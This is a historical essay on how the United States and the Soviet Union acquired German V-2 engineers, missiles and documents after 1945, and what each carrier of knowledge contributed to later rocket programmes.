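# The postwar recruitment of German rocket engineers and catching up by acquiring experts

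## The V-2 and what the Allies could take from Germany in 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union each took German rocket engineers, missiles and technical papers. Neither country had a long-range missile of its own in 1945, but by 1960 both had intercontinental missiles and had put satellites into orbit. Writers on technology often cite the episode as proof that a country that has fallen behind catches up by acquiring people, and that machines and papers matter much less. If this is true in general, a latecomer to any new industry should go after the leader's engineers first, even in an industry where machines build more machines. Copying an AI system that holds the same knowledge might then work equally well.

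Rocket engineers were a minority of the German scientists, engineers and technicians, or "specialists", whom the victors questioned, hired or carried off. American, British, French and Soviet teams also searched German industry for synthetic fuel, ceramics, colour film, machine tools and butter-making machinery. The historian O'Reagan (2014), in *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, calls the whole effort an unprecedented attempt at mass technology transfer. It produced a good deal of evidence about what does and does not transfer between countries.

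### The missile

The V-2, which its engineers called the A-4, was a ballistic missile. Its engine burned for about a minute, and the missile then coasted in an arc to its target. It carried alcohol as fuel and liquid oxygen to burn the alcohol. A turbopump forced the two liquids into the combustion chamber fast enough to produce about 25 tonnes of thrust. The missile's warhead weighed a tonne.

German engineers first flew the V-2 successfully in 1942, and from September 1944 Germany fired it at London, Antwerp, Paris and other cities. No air defence could stop it. The economic historian Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, gives its range as 240 km, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 Rocket* gives a maximum of 220 miles (about 350 km). Both sources put production at about 6,000 missiles. The museum reports that Germany launched more than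 2,600 of them at Allied cities, while Harrison puts the share at just over half.

Before 1945 no British, American or Soviet liquid-fuelled rocket had exceeded about 1.5 tonnes of thrust, roughly a sixteenth of the V-2's. The Soviet Katyusha, a small solid-fuelled missile that trucks fired in salvoes, led the world in its class, but it carried a 22 kg warhead only about 5 km. National wealth does not explain the German lead. Britain's economy was as large as Germany's and the American one was far larger, yet Harrison places both countries behind Germany in this field, the Americans well behind.

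The V-2 was poor value as a weapon. Many failed in flight, mostly because of a badly designed tail, and the rest were too inaccurate to achieve much with a conventional warhead. Harrison repeats an estimate that the programme may have cost Germany 50 percent more than the atomic bomb cost the United States. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later called his support for it "probably one of my most serious mistakes". But later developers would not have to fund the same exploratory work.

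Concentration-camp prisoners built the V-2 at the Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen in Thuringia, central Germany, and thousands of them died. The engineers knew how the factory ran. In a later summary of his research, O'Reagan writes that those America hired had at the very least been willing to work in plants that used enslaved labourers.

### Four carriers

A latecomer can acquire a technology through proof that it works, hardware, documents and people. All four were available in Germany in 1945, and some had leaked out earlier.

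The easiest thing to acquire was proof that a very large rocket could fly. In September 1944 Soviet troops overran a V-2 proving ground near Dębica, in south-eastern Poland, and sent fuel tanks, combustion chambers and pieces of the guidance system back to Moscow. Rocket engineers there examined the parts, in Harrison's words, with "slack-jawed incredulity". Soviet designers had not pursued the idea of a very large rocket before the war, and now they knew that someone had built one that flew. The parts were not nearly enough to build a rocket from, but the engineers immediately began to think about long-range missiles of their own. They did so before they knew anything about the atomic bomb, which would later give such missiles a warhead that justified the expense.

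Someone with a complete V-2 can measure it, take it apart and fire it, but still has to guess why a part has its particular shape and how the factory made it. Drawings and test records fill some of those gaps, since they specify dimensions and materials and show what the designers tried and dropped. The people who worked on the rocket can explain things that nobody thought to write down, and they also bring know-how.

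Know-how, or tacit knowledge, is practical skill that its holders cannot fully write down and that others learn by working with them. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. *The Institute Nordhausen*, a chapter of the Soviet guidance engineer Chertok's memoirs, gives a better one for the V-2. Around the turn of 1946, Sergei Korolev, who would later lead the Soviet missile programme, complained that his colleagues in Germany were spending too much effort on control systems. One of them, Nikolay Pilyugin, answered that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet the body of the rocket as well as the Germans had, but that the Soviet side still did not know how to make the instruments. Even with good copies, he said, they would have to learn how to steer the rocket somewhere other than "into the nearest garden".

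Pilyugin's remark about riveting also illustrates absorptive capacity, meaning the engineers, factories, materials and money a recipient already has, which determine how much it can use of what it acquires. Soviet industry had the sheet-metal skills to make the body, so it could learn most of what it needed from a V-2 hull, but it had no comparable base for making the gyroscopes and electronics.

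Absorptive capacity also makes it harder to rank the carriers in general, because the same acquisition is worth more to a country that lacks it. Harrison notes that the Soviet Union already had rocket specialists but had no concept of a V-2 until Germany supplied one. He therefore ranks the concept as most valuable to the Soviet Union, followed by the hardware and papers, and then the German specialists. He thinks the Germans were probably worth more to the Americans. If Harrison is right, the popular lesson about catching up by acquiring experts does not hold for the Soviet Union, one of the two countries used to support it.

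A victor might also take experts or equipment to keep them from a rival, whether or not it had any use for them itself. This is called denial. It was one reason the Americans shipped missiles out of the Mittelwerk ahead of the Red Army, along with wanting the rockets themselves. They practiced denial against their Western allies too. In 1946 Herman Ehrenspeck, a V-weapons researcher, went to jail after he threatened to leave for the French zone without permission and refused to surrender his papers to American investigators. The number of Germans a country held is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how much it learned from them.

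### Who got what

The Germans had developed the V-2 at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast. In February 1945 they moved most of the station's remaining staff and equipment near Nordhausen. The best engineers, the papers and the factory were now close together, and American troops reached them first.

The Americans got the larger share of the engineers, rockets and documents. They secured Wernher von Braun, the technical head of the programme, and most of the leading engineers, who later built American missiles and space rockets. They shipped about 100 V-2s out of the Mittelwerk. They also took about 14 tonnes of technical documents that von Braun and his colleagues had hidden in a tunnel in the Harz mountains.

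They had to hurry, because Nordhausen lay about a dozen kilometres inside the zone the Allies had assigned to the Soviet Union. Harrison dates the handover of the factory to 1 June 1945, which looks about a month too early. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*, Soviet engineers in Germany heard only at the end of June that their army was about to take over Thuringia, and Chertok reached Nordhausen on 14 July. (The site gives the year as 1946, evidently a slip, since by early 1946 he was already helping to run a research institute nearby.) The handover most likely took place in the first days of July, and Harrison's date may be a misprint for 1 July.

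The Soviet teams arrived with lists of German research and production sites and the key people at each, and by the end of 1945 at least thirty leading figures in Soviet rocketry were working in Germany. But they found little at Peenemünde, which had lost its most important people, its rockets and its papers, although one engineer there accidentally found a document describing a rocket-propelled supersonic bomber. Across the zone, the Soviet group counted ten complete V-2s, five of which it sent home, and a great many loose parts. At Kleinbodungen, near Nordhausen, a factory began assembling as many missiles as it could from what remained of the Mittelwerk's stock.

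The Soviets made up part of their shortage of documents by luck. At the end of the war, a consignment of German government papers bound for Austria had got stuck in Prague. A Soviet mission under the engineer Vasily Mishin found V-2 design documents among them and removed them without the knowledge of the Czechoslovak authorities. Chertok says that Mishin's party "got lucky" and that the Prague papers made it easier to start restoring the full set of drawings. Another mission brought the guidance system documentation from Vienna.

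People were the weakest part of what the Soviets acquired. About 200 German specialists, mostly from the middle ranks, had stayed near Nordhausen and took Soviet jobs. The only senior figure from Peenemünde among them was Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert who would lead the Germans working for the Soviets. By the spring of 1946, the number of German rocket specialists working in the Soviet zone had risen to 1,200. The Soviets attracted them with good rations, protection from denazification, and the chance to stay in Germany for the time being, which even von Braun could not get from the Americans.

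This division makes the V-2 a fairly good but rough natural comparison. The United States got the first-rank engineers and plenty of missiles and documents. The Soviet Union got second-rank staff, ten missiles and an incomplete set of documents, but it already had more rocket engineers of its own. Too many things differed to isolate the effect of the German engineers on the outcome.

### Documents or people

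Rockets were a military matter, and the armed forces wanted the engineers as well as the papers. In civilian industry, the western governments had to decide what was worth taking, and officials disagreed about what it takes to transfer a technology. Some thought copies of German patents, blueprints and test reports would be enough, especially since microfilm had made copying cheap. Others thought the useful knowledge was held by people, who could pass it on only through long personal contact. O'Reagan's study follows this argument through the American, British and French programmes.

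At first the Americans put great faith in documents. In October 1945 the president of the American Chemical Society called the results of other people's research "priceless". By then President Truman had ordered the Department of Commerce to publish captured German science and technology for the benefit of industry. Firms and trade associations nominated engineers, and the government put them in uniform with the nominal rank of colonel and sent them to Germany for two or three months. They could question managers and technicians and copy any document. When they returned, they were supposed to write a report that anyone could buy.

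There was too much paper for the system to handle. By O'Reagan's figures, the Americans screened about 3 billion pages and selected tens of millions for processing, at most a few percent. Cassidy (2019) notes in *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of O'Reagan's later book on the subject, that many of the microfilm reels went unread because they had no index. The investigators' own reports were often no help, because some investigators never wrote one and others handed in a few terse pages.

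Britain offers a better test, because British officials took great care over the written reports. The British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS), which ran the industrial investigations, wanted to benefit whole industries rather than single firms. It put competing companies on the same team so that each would stop the others from leaving out the interesting parts, and it sent copies of the reports to public libraries in industrial towns. The head of the American publication office admitted to envying the result. The Soviet Union bought the British and American reports for an estimated $400,000 a year.

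Even these reports did not give British firms all the information they needed. Courtaulds, a textile and chemical company, had already sent a team to a plant of the German chemical combine IG Farben. In 1946 it asked to go back, because only the technicians there could tell it what it needed for a plant of its own. In October the Association of British Chemical Manufacturers complained that "much of the 'know how' is impossible to put into words", and said that a first-hand visit would save a firm most of the usual trial and error. An official at the Ministry of Fuel and Power doubted that more than a few reports, if any, would let a British firm set up a German process. Sir Charles Darwin, a descendant of the naturalist, chaired the panel on hiring Germans. He had argued from its first meeting in December 1945 that employing them was far better than interrogating them.

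From July 1946, therefore, British officials let individual firms send their own people to German plants for longer stays and asked for less writing. A report can go to every firm in an industry, and to an ally, for the cost of printing, but an engineer's experience stays with him and his employer, so the new policy went against BIOS's principle of fairness between firms and strained its promise to share everything with the Americans. O'Reagan retells a story, which he could not confirm elsewhere, from veterans of the army unit that handled the shipping. In it, a textile investigator named Muschamp ordered the unit to send German machine tools to his own company. The officer in charge refused, and officials in London replied that he should address the crates to the Ministry of Supply, care of the company.

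In March 1947 *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, accused the western powers of keeping German secrets to themselves and said the BIOS reports contained too little information to be of any value. British officials answered that the Soviet embassy kept buying the reports. British industry had also been complaining for months that the reports contained too little information.

French officials on the civilian side took the opposite view. In March 1946 the German affairs service of the economics ministry argued that a scientist in a foreign country, cut off from colleagues and surroundings, became "practically sterile", and that moving whole laboratories would also destroy most of their value. The general in charge of the French exploitation agency agreed, arguing that researchers work in teams and that a few technicians removed from a laboratory could not go on as before. France therefore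 left most civilian laboratories where they were and placed French trainees in them to learn the methods and monitor the research. Within a year the scheme had disappointed its sponsors as a means of control. O'Reagan thinks it may have done French industry more good in the long run, through the working relationships it left between the two countries.

It is hard to tell how far this policy came from a belief that experts become less effective when moved abroad. That belief was convenient for the French government, because money was short and hiring Germans was politically embarrassing. The French armed forces did not share it and were recruiting hundreds of German technicians, including V-2 veterans.

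Officials who started from different assumptions ended up agreeing that documents were not enough. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said in 1948 that the best way to send information was to "wrap it up in a person". But in the British and French experience, the knowledge often belonged to a team in its own workplace, and one person might carry away only part of it. Both findings concern firms and ministries that were choosing between documents and contact with Germans. Nobody tried using people without hardware or papers, so the findings do not show that people alone would have been sufficient.

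### The American disappointment

Many American investigators had expected German industry to be ahead of their own and complained that it was mostly behind. An automotive engineer reported that German vehicles were less dependable than American ones. A specialist in high-pressure hydraulics, who had thought the Germans far advanced, found equipment with a lower margin of safety than American industry would accept. A writer in *American Machinist* judged that fewer than one report in ten contained anything American firms could use. Even in chemicals, the industry in which Germany took the most pride, an editorial in July 1945 said that American producers had nothing to learn from German synthetic rubber.

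These witnesses had interests that could have affected their accounts. The machine-tool builders' association worried that a public display of captured German machines might make Americans think less of American ones, and a firm that had found a useful process had good reason to keep quiet about it. The agencies needed successes to justify their budgets. The Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT), which coordinated the American work in Germany, suggested in its final report that the United States would gain a thousand times what the project had cost, but it also conceded a general impression that American industry was far ahead. O'Reagan takes these interests into account and still considers the disappointment genuine, because it appears in so many trades and kinds of publication.

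He offers two explanations. The first is that American industry had probably caught up with Germany between the 1910s and the 1930s without quite noticing, while German engineering kept its older reputation and wartime propaganda about super-weapons added to it. The second is that a good deal of German technology was excellent only for German conditions. Making petrol from coal was a remarkable feat of chemistry and made sense for a country with plenty of coal and no secure supply of oil, but it was of little use to a country with oil of its own. Production methods that relied on slave labour were also no model for a peacetime factory.

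When firms did report a gain, it was often the assurance that a product was possible. The American Smelting and Refining Company developed a product by a process entirely different from the German one, but said the German example had given it the confidence to begin. It believed this was the most common benefit of the investigations. An American maker of a white filler for rubber also used entirely different methods, and a trade editor credited the Germans with planting the idea. Both companies already had everything else they needed to develop a product.

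The disappointment bears on an old dispute over how much German knowledge was worth to the Allies. In 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the United States and Britain of taking about $10 billion in hidden reparations in the form of German patents and knowledge. The historian John Gimbel, writing in 1990, thought the figure was probably not far off. O'Reagan objects that such estimates add up what German firms had spent on research, as though copying a document were the same as taking a machine. A German firm still has its knowledge after an American photographs its files, and the American gains nothing until someone at home understands the material and makes it work.

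Cassidy judges the gains somewhat more favorably, saying that the transfer let American engineers make full use of valuable technologies they had lacked in chemical manufacturing and aerospace. O'Reagan agrees about aerospace, and considers the importance of the German innovations of the 1930s and 1940s beyond dispute. American machine-tool makers who toured German plants usually saw versions of equipment they already owned, whereas American rocket engineers had no equivalent of the V-2.

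## The American recruits, from Operation Overcast to the Saturn V

The V-2 was one of the few captured technologies with no American equivalent, and the US Army wanted its engineers as well as its parts. In late 1944 Colonel Gervais Trichel, who ran the rocket branch of Army Ordnance (the service that developed and bought the Army's weapons), contracted with General Electric to develop long-range missiles under the name Project Hermes. He also sent Major Robert Staver to London to work with British intelligence on a ranked list of German rocket technicians, which Wernher von Braun topped. NASA's (2023) history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which von Braun later directed, counts Trichel among the few Americans who had thought about what to do with the German engineers before they surrendered.

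Von Braun and his group surrendered in Bavaria on 2 May 1945. About three weeks later, American officers cabled the War Department to urge that 100 of the 400 specialists in custody go to the United States, where they might help in the war against Japan.

### From Overcast to citizenship

In July 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved a secret recruitment programme called Overcast. NASA's Marshall history dates the decision to 6 July and gives a ceiling of 350 experts in all fields, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* (2007) dates it to 20 July. The original reason for bringing the experts over was the war against Japan, but Japan had surrendered by the time the first seven rocket engineers landed in September.

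The size of the rocket group was negotiated. Colonel Holger Toftoy of Army Ordnance asked for 300 people and got permission for 100. Von Braun insisted that he could not usefully move fewer than 520, but helped cut the list to 127. The Germans had some leverage because the French, British and Soviets were also interested in them. One of them later said that the group despised the French, feared the Soviets and did not believe the British could afford them.

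The Americans renamed the programme Paperclip, after the clips on the chosen candidates' files. Some accounts date the change to November 1945 and others to March 1946. By then the armed services wanted the specialists for their own research and, increasingly, to keep them away from the Soviet Union. On 3 September 1946 President Truman approved an expanded programme for up to 1,000 specialists, who would live in the United States under temporary military custody. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), an office under the Joint Chiefs, compiled the files and ran the programme.

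Many recruits arrived without a valid visa. Hans Ziegler, an electronics engineer, signed his first contract with the Army Signal Corps in March 1947. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) describes how an officer reported regularly on his work and behaviour while investigators read his private letters. In May 1949 the Signal Corps sent him with an escort to Niagara Falls, where he crossed into Canada and came back, which gave him a lawful entry to the United States. He became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954, and ended his career as director of a laboratory with 400 staff. The rocket engineers in Texas started on one-year contracts and, according to Weapons and Warfare, could at first leave their base only with an Army escort. In early 1950 they entered the country lawfully in the same way, by crossing the Mexican border and returning.

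### How many came

The total often given in popular accounts, more than 1,600 specialists by 1959, is probably too high because it seems to count files rather than arrivals. Hagmann reports that 642 specialists entered under Paperclip and related programmes between May 1945 and December 1952, and that the surviving case files contain 1,704 names. The National Archives' Interagency Working Group (IWG) describes the files as covering more than 1,500 people who were brought to the United States. But when Michael Neufeld, a historian at the National Air and Space Museum, and an intern classified the first 225 files in alphabetical order, they found that only 128 of those people had immigrated under the programmes.

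If the same share holds for all 1,704 names, about 970 people came. Neufeld gave a similar figure in an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), saying that at least 1,000 had come by the 1960s. The true total could be somewhat higher. The journalist Linda Hunt counted 267 arrivals between 1958 and 1960, a period almost absent from Neufeld's sample, and she says many files later disappeared.

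Of the 128 immigrants in the sample, 87 (68 percent) were aerospace specialists. Most of these did not belong to von Braun's group. Neufeld estimates that von Braun's American group made up about 20 percent of all the recruits. The Air Force sponsored about 45 percent of the immigrants in his sample, many of them specialists in aircraft and high-speed flight. Others worked on electronics, optics and chemistry. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist whom the Signal Corps hired in 1947, moved to private industry and in 1959 devised a way to electrically isolate components on one piece of semiconductor, an important step towards the integrated circuit.

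### Keeping experts from the Soviet Union

The American government wanted some recruits mainly to keep the Soviet Union from hiring them. A British government paper reproduced by History Commons reports unofficial word that the Americans would remove about 1,000 German experts and their families "expressly to deny them" to a potentially hostile power. Morgan, a reporter in Berlin, had already written in February 1946 that the wartime allies were behaving more like enemies in the search for scientists (*U.S., British battle Russians in sinister 'game' for scientists*).

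The Americans could keep German experts from the Soviets without employing them. Before handing Saxony and Thuringia to the Soviets, they moved specialists and their families west, an estimated 1,800 technicians and scientists by 1947. Most of them went to country villages with no laboratories or work, where they received a stipend and reported to the police twice a week.

The results were poor, at least in atomic energy. In *German Scientists*, an internal CIA memorandum from 1950, a division chief called the denial effort "almost a complete failure" and listed a dozen scientists already in the Soviet Union or its satellites. He blamed unclear policy and immigration rules. He thought closing the zonal borders would never work unless the United States also made the scientists attractive offers. When one physicist came from the Soviet Union to the American zone on a recruiting trip, American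 officials had no firm job to offer him. They considered kidnapping him, but he returned to the Soviet Union.

The policy worked better in rocketry because the Americans already had nearly all the senior people. Denial was still an official purpose in August 1951, when a CIA memorandum described Project 63, one of Paperclip's successors, as the JIOA's denial programme.

### The recruits' Nazi records

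According to Nuremberg Media's *Harry Truman Approves Operation Paperclip* (2021), Truman approved the operation on the condition that it exclude anyone who had been more than a nominal participant in the Nazi Party or had actively supported Nazi militarism.

A strict reading would have excluded some of the most valuable people. Von Braun had joined the party in 1937 and in 1940 had become a junior officer in the SS, which ran the concentration camps. Neufeld thinks he did both under pressure and finds little evidence that he shared the party's racial ideology. But von Braun had visited the Mittelwerk, the underground V-2 factory, and knew how prisoners lived and died there. In 1943 Arthur Rudolph, chief engineer of the Peenemünde factory, enthusiastically supported using camp prisoners and helped to obtain them. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 prisoners' deaths to the V-2 programme, about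 twice as many as the missile killed at its targets.

Hunt (1991), in *Secret Agenda*, accuses the JIOA of evading the president's rule. She writes that in 1948 its officers defied orders by removing evidence of war crimes and ardent Nazism from the records of scientists they wanted. Rudolph is the usual example. According to the Rutherford Institute's *Nazis in America*, his 1945 evaluation read "100% Nazi, dangerous type, security threat", and a later version stated that nothing in his records marked him as a war criminal or an ardent Nazi. The journalist Annie Jacobsen also told Tri States Public Radio (2014) that intelligence staff had rewritten dossiers because Pentagon generals wanted the scientists.

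In 1990 the historian John Gimbel attacked the claim that Paperclip brought in people with serious Nazi records illegally and against presidential orders. Neufeld, who knows the files well, thinks Gimbel demolished Hunt's central thesis. He also complains that her footnotes make her documents very hard to trace, but credits her with uncovering long-classified scandals.

Neufeld accepts that there was a cover-up. He says the Defense Department swept the Nazi records of von Braun and others "under the rug", where they largely stayed until the Justice Department began investigating in the 1980s. But he and Gimbel reject the idea that officers did this without the government's knowledge. Their reading seems better, since Justice Department officials acknowledge in the press report *Did U.S. Cast Blind Eye to Nazi's Past?* that neither the slave labour at the Mittelwerk nor Rudolph's position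 there had been a secret. Rudolph, who had managed the Saturn V programme, left the country in 1984.

Neufeld also suggests that if America took more than its share of compromised people, it did so as a side effect of taking the best technical group. The most qualified aerospace specialists were mostly young men from educated middle-class families, a group that leaned towards National Socialism, and party membership helped their careers.

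### Five years in the desert

Six of the first seven engineers to arrive went to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where their first job was to sort and translate the captured Peenemünde documents. Von Braun went to Fort Bliss, near El Paso in Texas, where Toftoy was reassembling the group, and most of the others had joined him by the spring of 1946.

At the nearby White Sands range in New Mexico, the Germans helped the Army launch its captured V-2s. The first flew on 16 April 1946, and *Air & Space Forces Magazine* counts 63 more. The engineers taught soldiers and General Electric's staff to handle, prepare and fire the missile so that the Americans could eventually manage without them. Scientists put instruments in the nose to measure temperature, pressure and radiation in the upper atmosphere. Under the Hermes contract, General Electric also worked with the Germans to modify the V-2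 to carry heavier loads and perform better. In the Bumper series, a small American rocket called the WAC Corporal rode on top of a V-2 as a second stage, and one WAC Corporal reached an altitude of 393 km.

All this gave American contractors experience but made little use of the people who had designed the world's only long-range ballistic missile. The Army gave von Braun's group no large new missile to develop until the Korean War. Invention & Technology's *Out-of-This-World Exhibits* says the group spent five years at Fort Bliss as "alien employees". The United States by then had the people, the papers, the missiles and the strongest economy in the world, but it had not yet decided that a long-range rocket was worth paying for.

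### From Redstone to Saturn

In 1950 the Army moved the group to Redstone Arsenal, a wartime munitions works at Huntsville, Alabama. The Germans were a small part of the new establishment. The transfer involved about 1,000 people, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Marshall Space Flight Center*, and the Army immediately began hiring more American technical and administrative staff (Marshall Retirees, 2023).

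Their first assignment was the Redstone, a battlefield missile. It first flew on 20 August 1953, and the team fired 36 more test missiles before the Army declared it operational in 1958. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023) attributes the long test programme to a cautious, step-by-step style that the engineers had developed at Peenemünde. The Army had asked for a range of 160 km, but the finished missile could fly about 400 km, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. The Redstone was the first weapon that von Braun's team put into American service, thirteen years after he arrived, and it flew roughly as far as the V-2 with a much heavier warhead.

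The team used the Redstone as the basis for the Jupiter, which had a range of about 3,200 km. It also built the Jupiter-C, a modified Redstone with upper stages, which put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit on 31 January 1958. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, an American group that had begun its rocket work before the war, supplied the satellite and the solid-fuel upper stages.

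The group joined NASA, the new civilian space agency, in 1960 and became the core of the Marshall Space Flight Center, with von Braun as director. It led the development of the Saturn rockets, including the Saturn V that carried astronauts to the Moon. Saturn is the strongest evidence for the value of the Germans recruited by the United States. But the first Saturn flew only in 1961, sixteen years after they arrived, and the Saturn V in 1967. American companies built the engines and most of the stages, and by then most of Marshall's staff were Americans.

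### What it meant to move a team

French officials had worried that a scientist taken out of his laboratory would achieve little. The US Army partly avoided this problem by moving a working group of 127 people together. They amounted to less than 3 percent of the nearly 5,000 staff at Peenemünde when the V-2 first flew, but von Braun made sure that they represented a cross-section of his organisation.

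A rocket fails if any one of its systems fails, so an engine expert cannot do much alone. At Peenemünde the army had put research, development and production on one site, a principle that von Braun's military superior called "everything under one roof". Each project manager could use every laboratory, and researchers were available to help when production had problems. Few of the engineers had worked on rockets before. They had trained in physics, chemistry and mechanical or electrical engineering, and they learned rocketry from each other during hundreds of test firings. Much of what they knew was therefore how their own work fitted with everyone else's.

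Von Braun rebuilt this arrangement in Huntsville. According to *NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center*, an article on the centre's history, he believed that engineers needed "dirty hands", meaning practical knowledge and close contact with the builders. He therefore kept design, manufacture and testing close together. American engineers who joined the German group could learn its methods by working within it, in a way that reports would not have allowed.

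An expert who came alone could be hard to place. Editha Karl-Kroupa, an inorganic microchemist known for her research on radium, arrived in June 1953. Most government laboratories had no interest in her speciality or expected trouble over her security clearance. Hagmann describes how the JIOA wrote to more than 20 large corporations on her behalf while she waited in a New York hotel. She started work at the chemical company Monsanto in January 1954.

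The Huntsville team went to an American aircraft company for the Redstone's engine instead of designing one itself, a limitation that its reputation tends to obscure.

### How North American Aviation learned to build engines

North American Aviation had mass-produced bombers and fighters during the war but had no experience with large rocket engines. In March 1946 it won an Air Force contract for a long-range missile that became the Navaho, a winged cruise missile with a rocket booster. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2020) traces the company's engine work stage by stage, and comes about as close as any account of the American case to showing what each carrier of the technology contributed.

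The company's engineers began by taking apart two V-2 engines, examining every piece, then reassembling and testing them. They then redrew the engine for American materials, fasteners, seals and workshop methods. They built three of these copies and ran liquid through them but never fired them, because in early 1947 they got access to a more advanced German engine and started again from that.

The standard V-2 engine mixed its fuel and oxygen through 18 burner cups on top of a roughly spherical chamber, with a maze of oxygen pipes. The advanced version replaced the cups with one large injector, a plate full of small holes that sprayed the two liquids together. It would have been far simpler to make, but the Germans had never got it to work reliably, because the flame became unstable and could destroy the engine. North American had the same trouble until its engineers found, by trial and error,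 a pattern of holes that stopped the instability by making jets of fuel strike each other and jets of oxygen strike each other. McCutcheon calls this the first problem the American team solved that the Germans had not solved.

Samuel Hoffman, who had been chief engineer at the American aircraft engine maker Lycoming, led the engine work, and he and his team did the design. German specialists helped. Hoffman met von Braun and Konrad Dannenberg, who had worked on the single injector, and hired Dieter Huzel, a leading test engineer from Peenemünde, to design and build the test facilities. Other Peenemünde veterans consulted, and one suggestion, a device that shut an engine down when it began to burn roughly, saved many combustion chambers.

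Even with this help, the company made expensive mistakes. On 2 March 1950 its new combustion chamber exploded at its first firing, in front of important guests. A designer had made the liquid oxygen dome out of mild steel, not realising that the metal turns brittle at such low temperatures. The Peenemünde engineers had handled liquid oxygen for more than a decade, so having a few more of them on the premises might have prevented the mistake. The complete engine first ran successfully on 15 November 1950.

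The result went back to the Germans. Von Braun's team asked North American to adapt the engine for the Redstone, and the company had the first one ready to ship in July 1953. McCutcheon compares the final version with the V-2 engine:

| | V-2 engine (1943) | Redstone engine, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust at sea level | about 25 tonnes | about 38 tonnes |
| Engine weight | about 1,130 kg | about 670 kg |
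| Thrust divided by weight | 22 | 56 |

After this there was little left to learn from the German design. For the next Navaho engine, the company built the chamber wall from thin steel tubes cooled by the fuel running through them. An engineer at another American firm, Reaction Motors, had applied for a patent on this method in 1950. The company also stopped driving the pumps with steam from hydrogen peroxide, the German method, and instead burned a little of the rocket's own propellant to drive them. The Air Force cancelled the Navaho in 1957 after spending $690 million on its research and development, but the company's engine division, named Rocketdyne in 1955, was already supplying engines from this line for other missiles. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rocket Engine Evolution* traces the line from the Redstone to the Jupiter and the Thor, and Drew Ex Machina's *A History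 of American Rocket Engine Development* adds the Atlas.

The Saturn engines have the same ancestry. Rocketdyne developed the Saturn I's engine from the one in the Thor and Jupiter. According to another NASA history, work on the much larger engines that led to those of the Saturn V began with a study the Air Force ordered from the company in 1955, before NASA existed for von Braun's group to join.

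### Missiles from other teams

Most of the American nuclear missile force came from companies and services outside Huntsville. The Air Force, which got responsibility for intercontinental missiles, gave the Atlas to Convair, the Titan to Martin and the shorter-range Thor to Douglas. The Navy developed the Polaris for submarines. Von Braun's team developed the Redstone and the Jupiter. In late 1956 the Defense Department limited the Army to missiles with a range of 320 km or less, so the Army had to hand over the Jupiter's deployment to the Air Force.

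German work influenced all of these programmes, however. The Atlas began in 1946 as a Convair study under Karel Bossart, which one account describes as a sort of Americanised V-2. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Bossart copied the V-2's shape so that his designers could use German data. He made the missile much lighter, used a small existing engine from Reaction Motors, and steered by swivelling the engines. He had no German team, took mostly written material from Germany, and knew enough to see which parts of it to discard. Builders of the later intercontinental missiles also started from V-2 data on handling very cold liquids, because nobody had any other data on that scale.

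The Titan program was linked to the Germans through personal contacts. According to a Martin executive cited in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, the company made these contacts at Fort Bliss, and they continued into the Titan years. Their value is hard to measure, but Martin clearly did not have to employ the Germans to learn from them.

The Polaris owed less to the German engineers. In 1947 the Navy launched a V-2 from an aircraft carrier, and the missile broke up in flames at 1,500 metres. Fear of a similar accident on board a ship made the Navy wary of liquid fuel. In late 1956 it left the joint Jupiter programme to develop the solid-fuel Polaris, although according to NASA's Saturn history the missile's guidance system came from the work with von Braun's agency. The Minuteman, the Air Force's solid-fuel intercontinental missile, seems the most independent of the group. A contributor to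 an online forum thread, *No German scientists/technology for the Wallies*, says that the Atlas, Titan and Minuteman were all developed without German input. That goes too far for the Atlas and Titan but is more plausible for the Minuteman, since American work on solid rockets went back to Caltech's wartime boosters for aircraft take-off and owed little to the V-2.

Aircraft designers got one of their most useful German ideas without hiring anyone. George Schairer, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, was visiting a captured research centre near Braunschweig when he read German results showing that swept-back wings delay the sharp changes in airflow near the speed of sound. On 10 May 1945 he explained the principle in a handwritten letter home and asked a colleague to pass those pages to six other aircraft companies. Boeing redesigned its B-47 bomber with wings swept back 35 degrees, and North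 American accepted a six-month delay to do the same with a new fighter. Schairer wrote that the effect was "quite reasonable on second thought". He already knew the theory behind it, and the companies had wind tunnels and designers ready to use it. Rocket engine design was harder to pass on in writing, because engineers had to learn so much of it from tests and failures.

### How much time the Germans saved

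The best-informed estimate of the overall benefit comes from Neufeld, who told the National WWII Museum in 2019 that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher "by as much as a decade". This is a historian's judgment, not a calculation, and "as much as" makes a decade the upper limit. The estimate covers V-2 technology as a whole in both the Soviet Union and the United States, so it includes the benefit of the missiles, the documents and the proof that a large rocket could fly, as well as the people. Neufeld notes in the same answer that both countries had their own rocket groups before the Germans came.

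Nobody can split that decade neatly between the four, but the American record suggests that the specialists account for only part of it. North American began with captured engines and Bossart with German data. Both would probably have made progress without von Braun's group in the country, though more slowly and with more failures. The specialists seem to have mattered more for the Redstone, Jupiter and Saturn rockets, where the same engineers had to make a complete vehicle work.

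American decisions lost some of the time that the Germans had saved. Bossart's test missile flew three times in 1948, and each time the engine cut out early. His engineers found the fault, but the budget ran out before they could fly a fourth, and work on the Atlas did not begin until 1951. The Air Force meanwhile preferred cruise missiles, because early nuclear warheads were too heavy for any ballistic missile it knew how to build. More German rocket engineers would not have made the warheads lighter. The Air Force changed its priorities when the Atomic Energy Commission produced lighter hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s.

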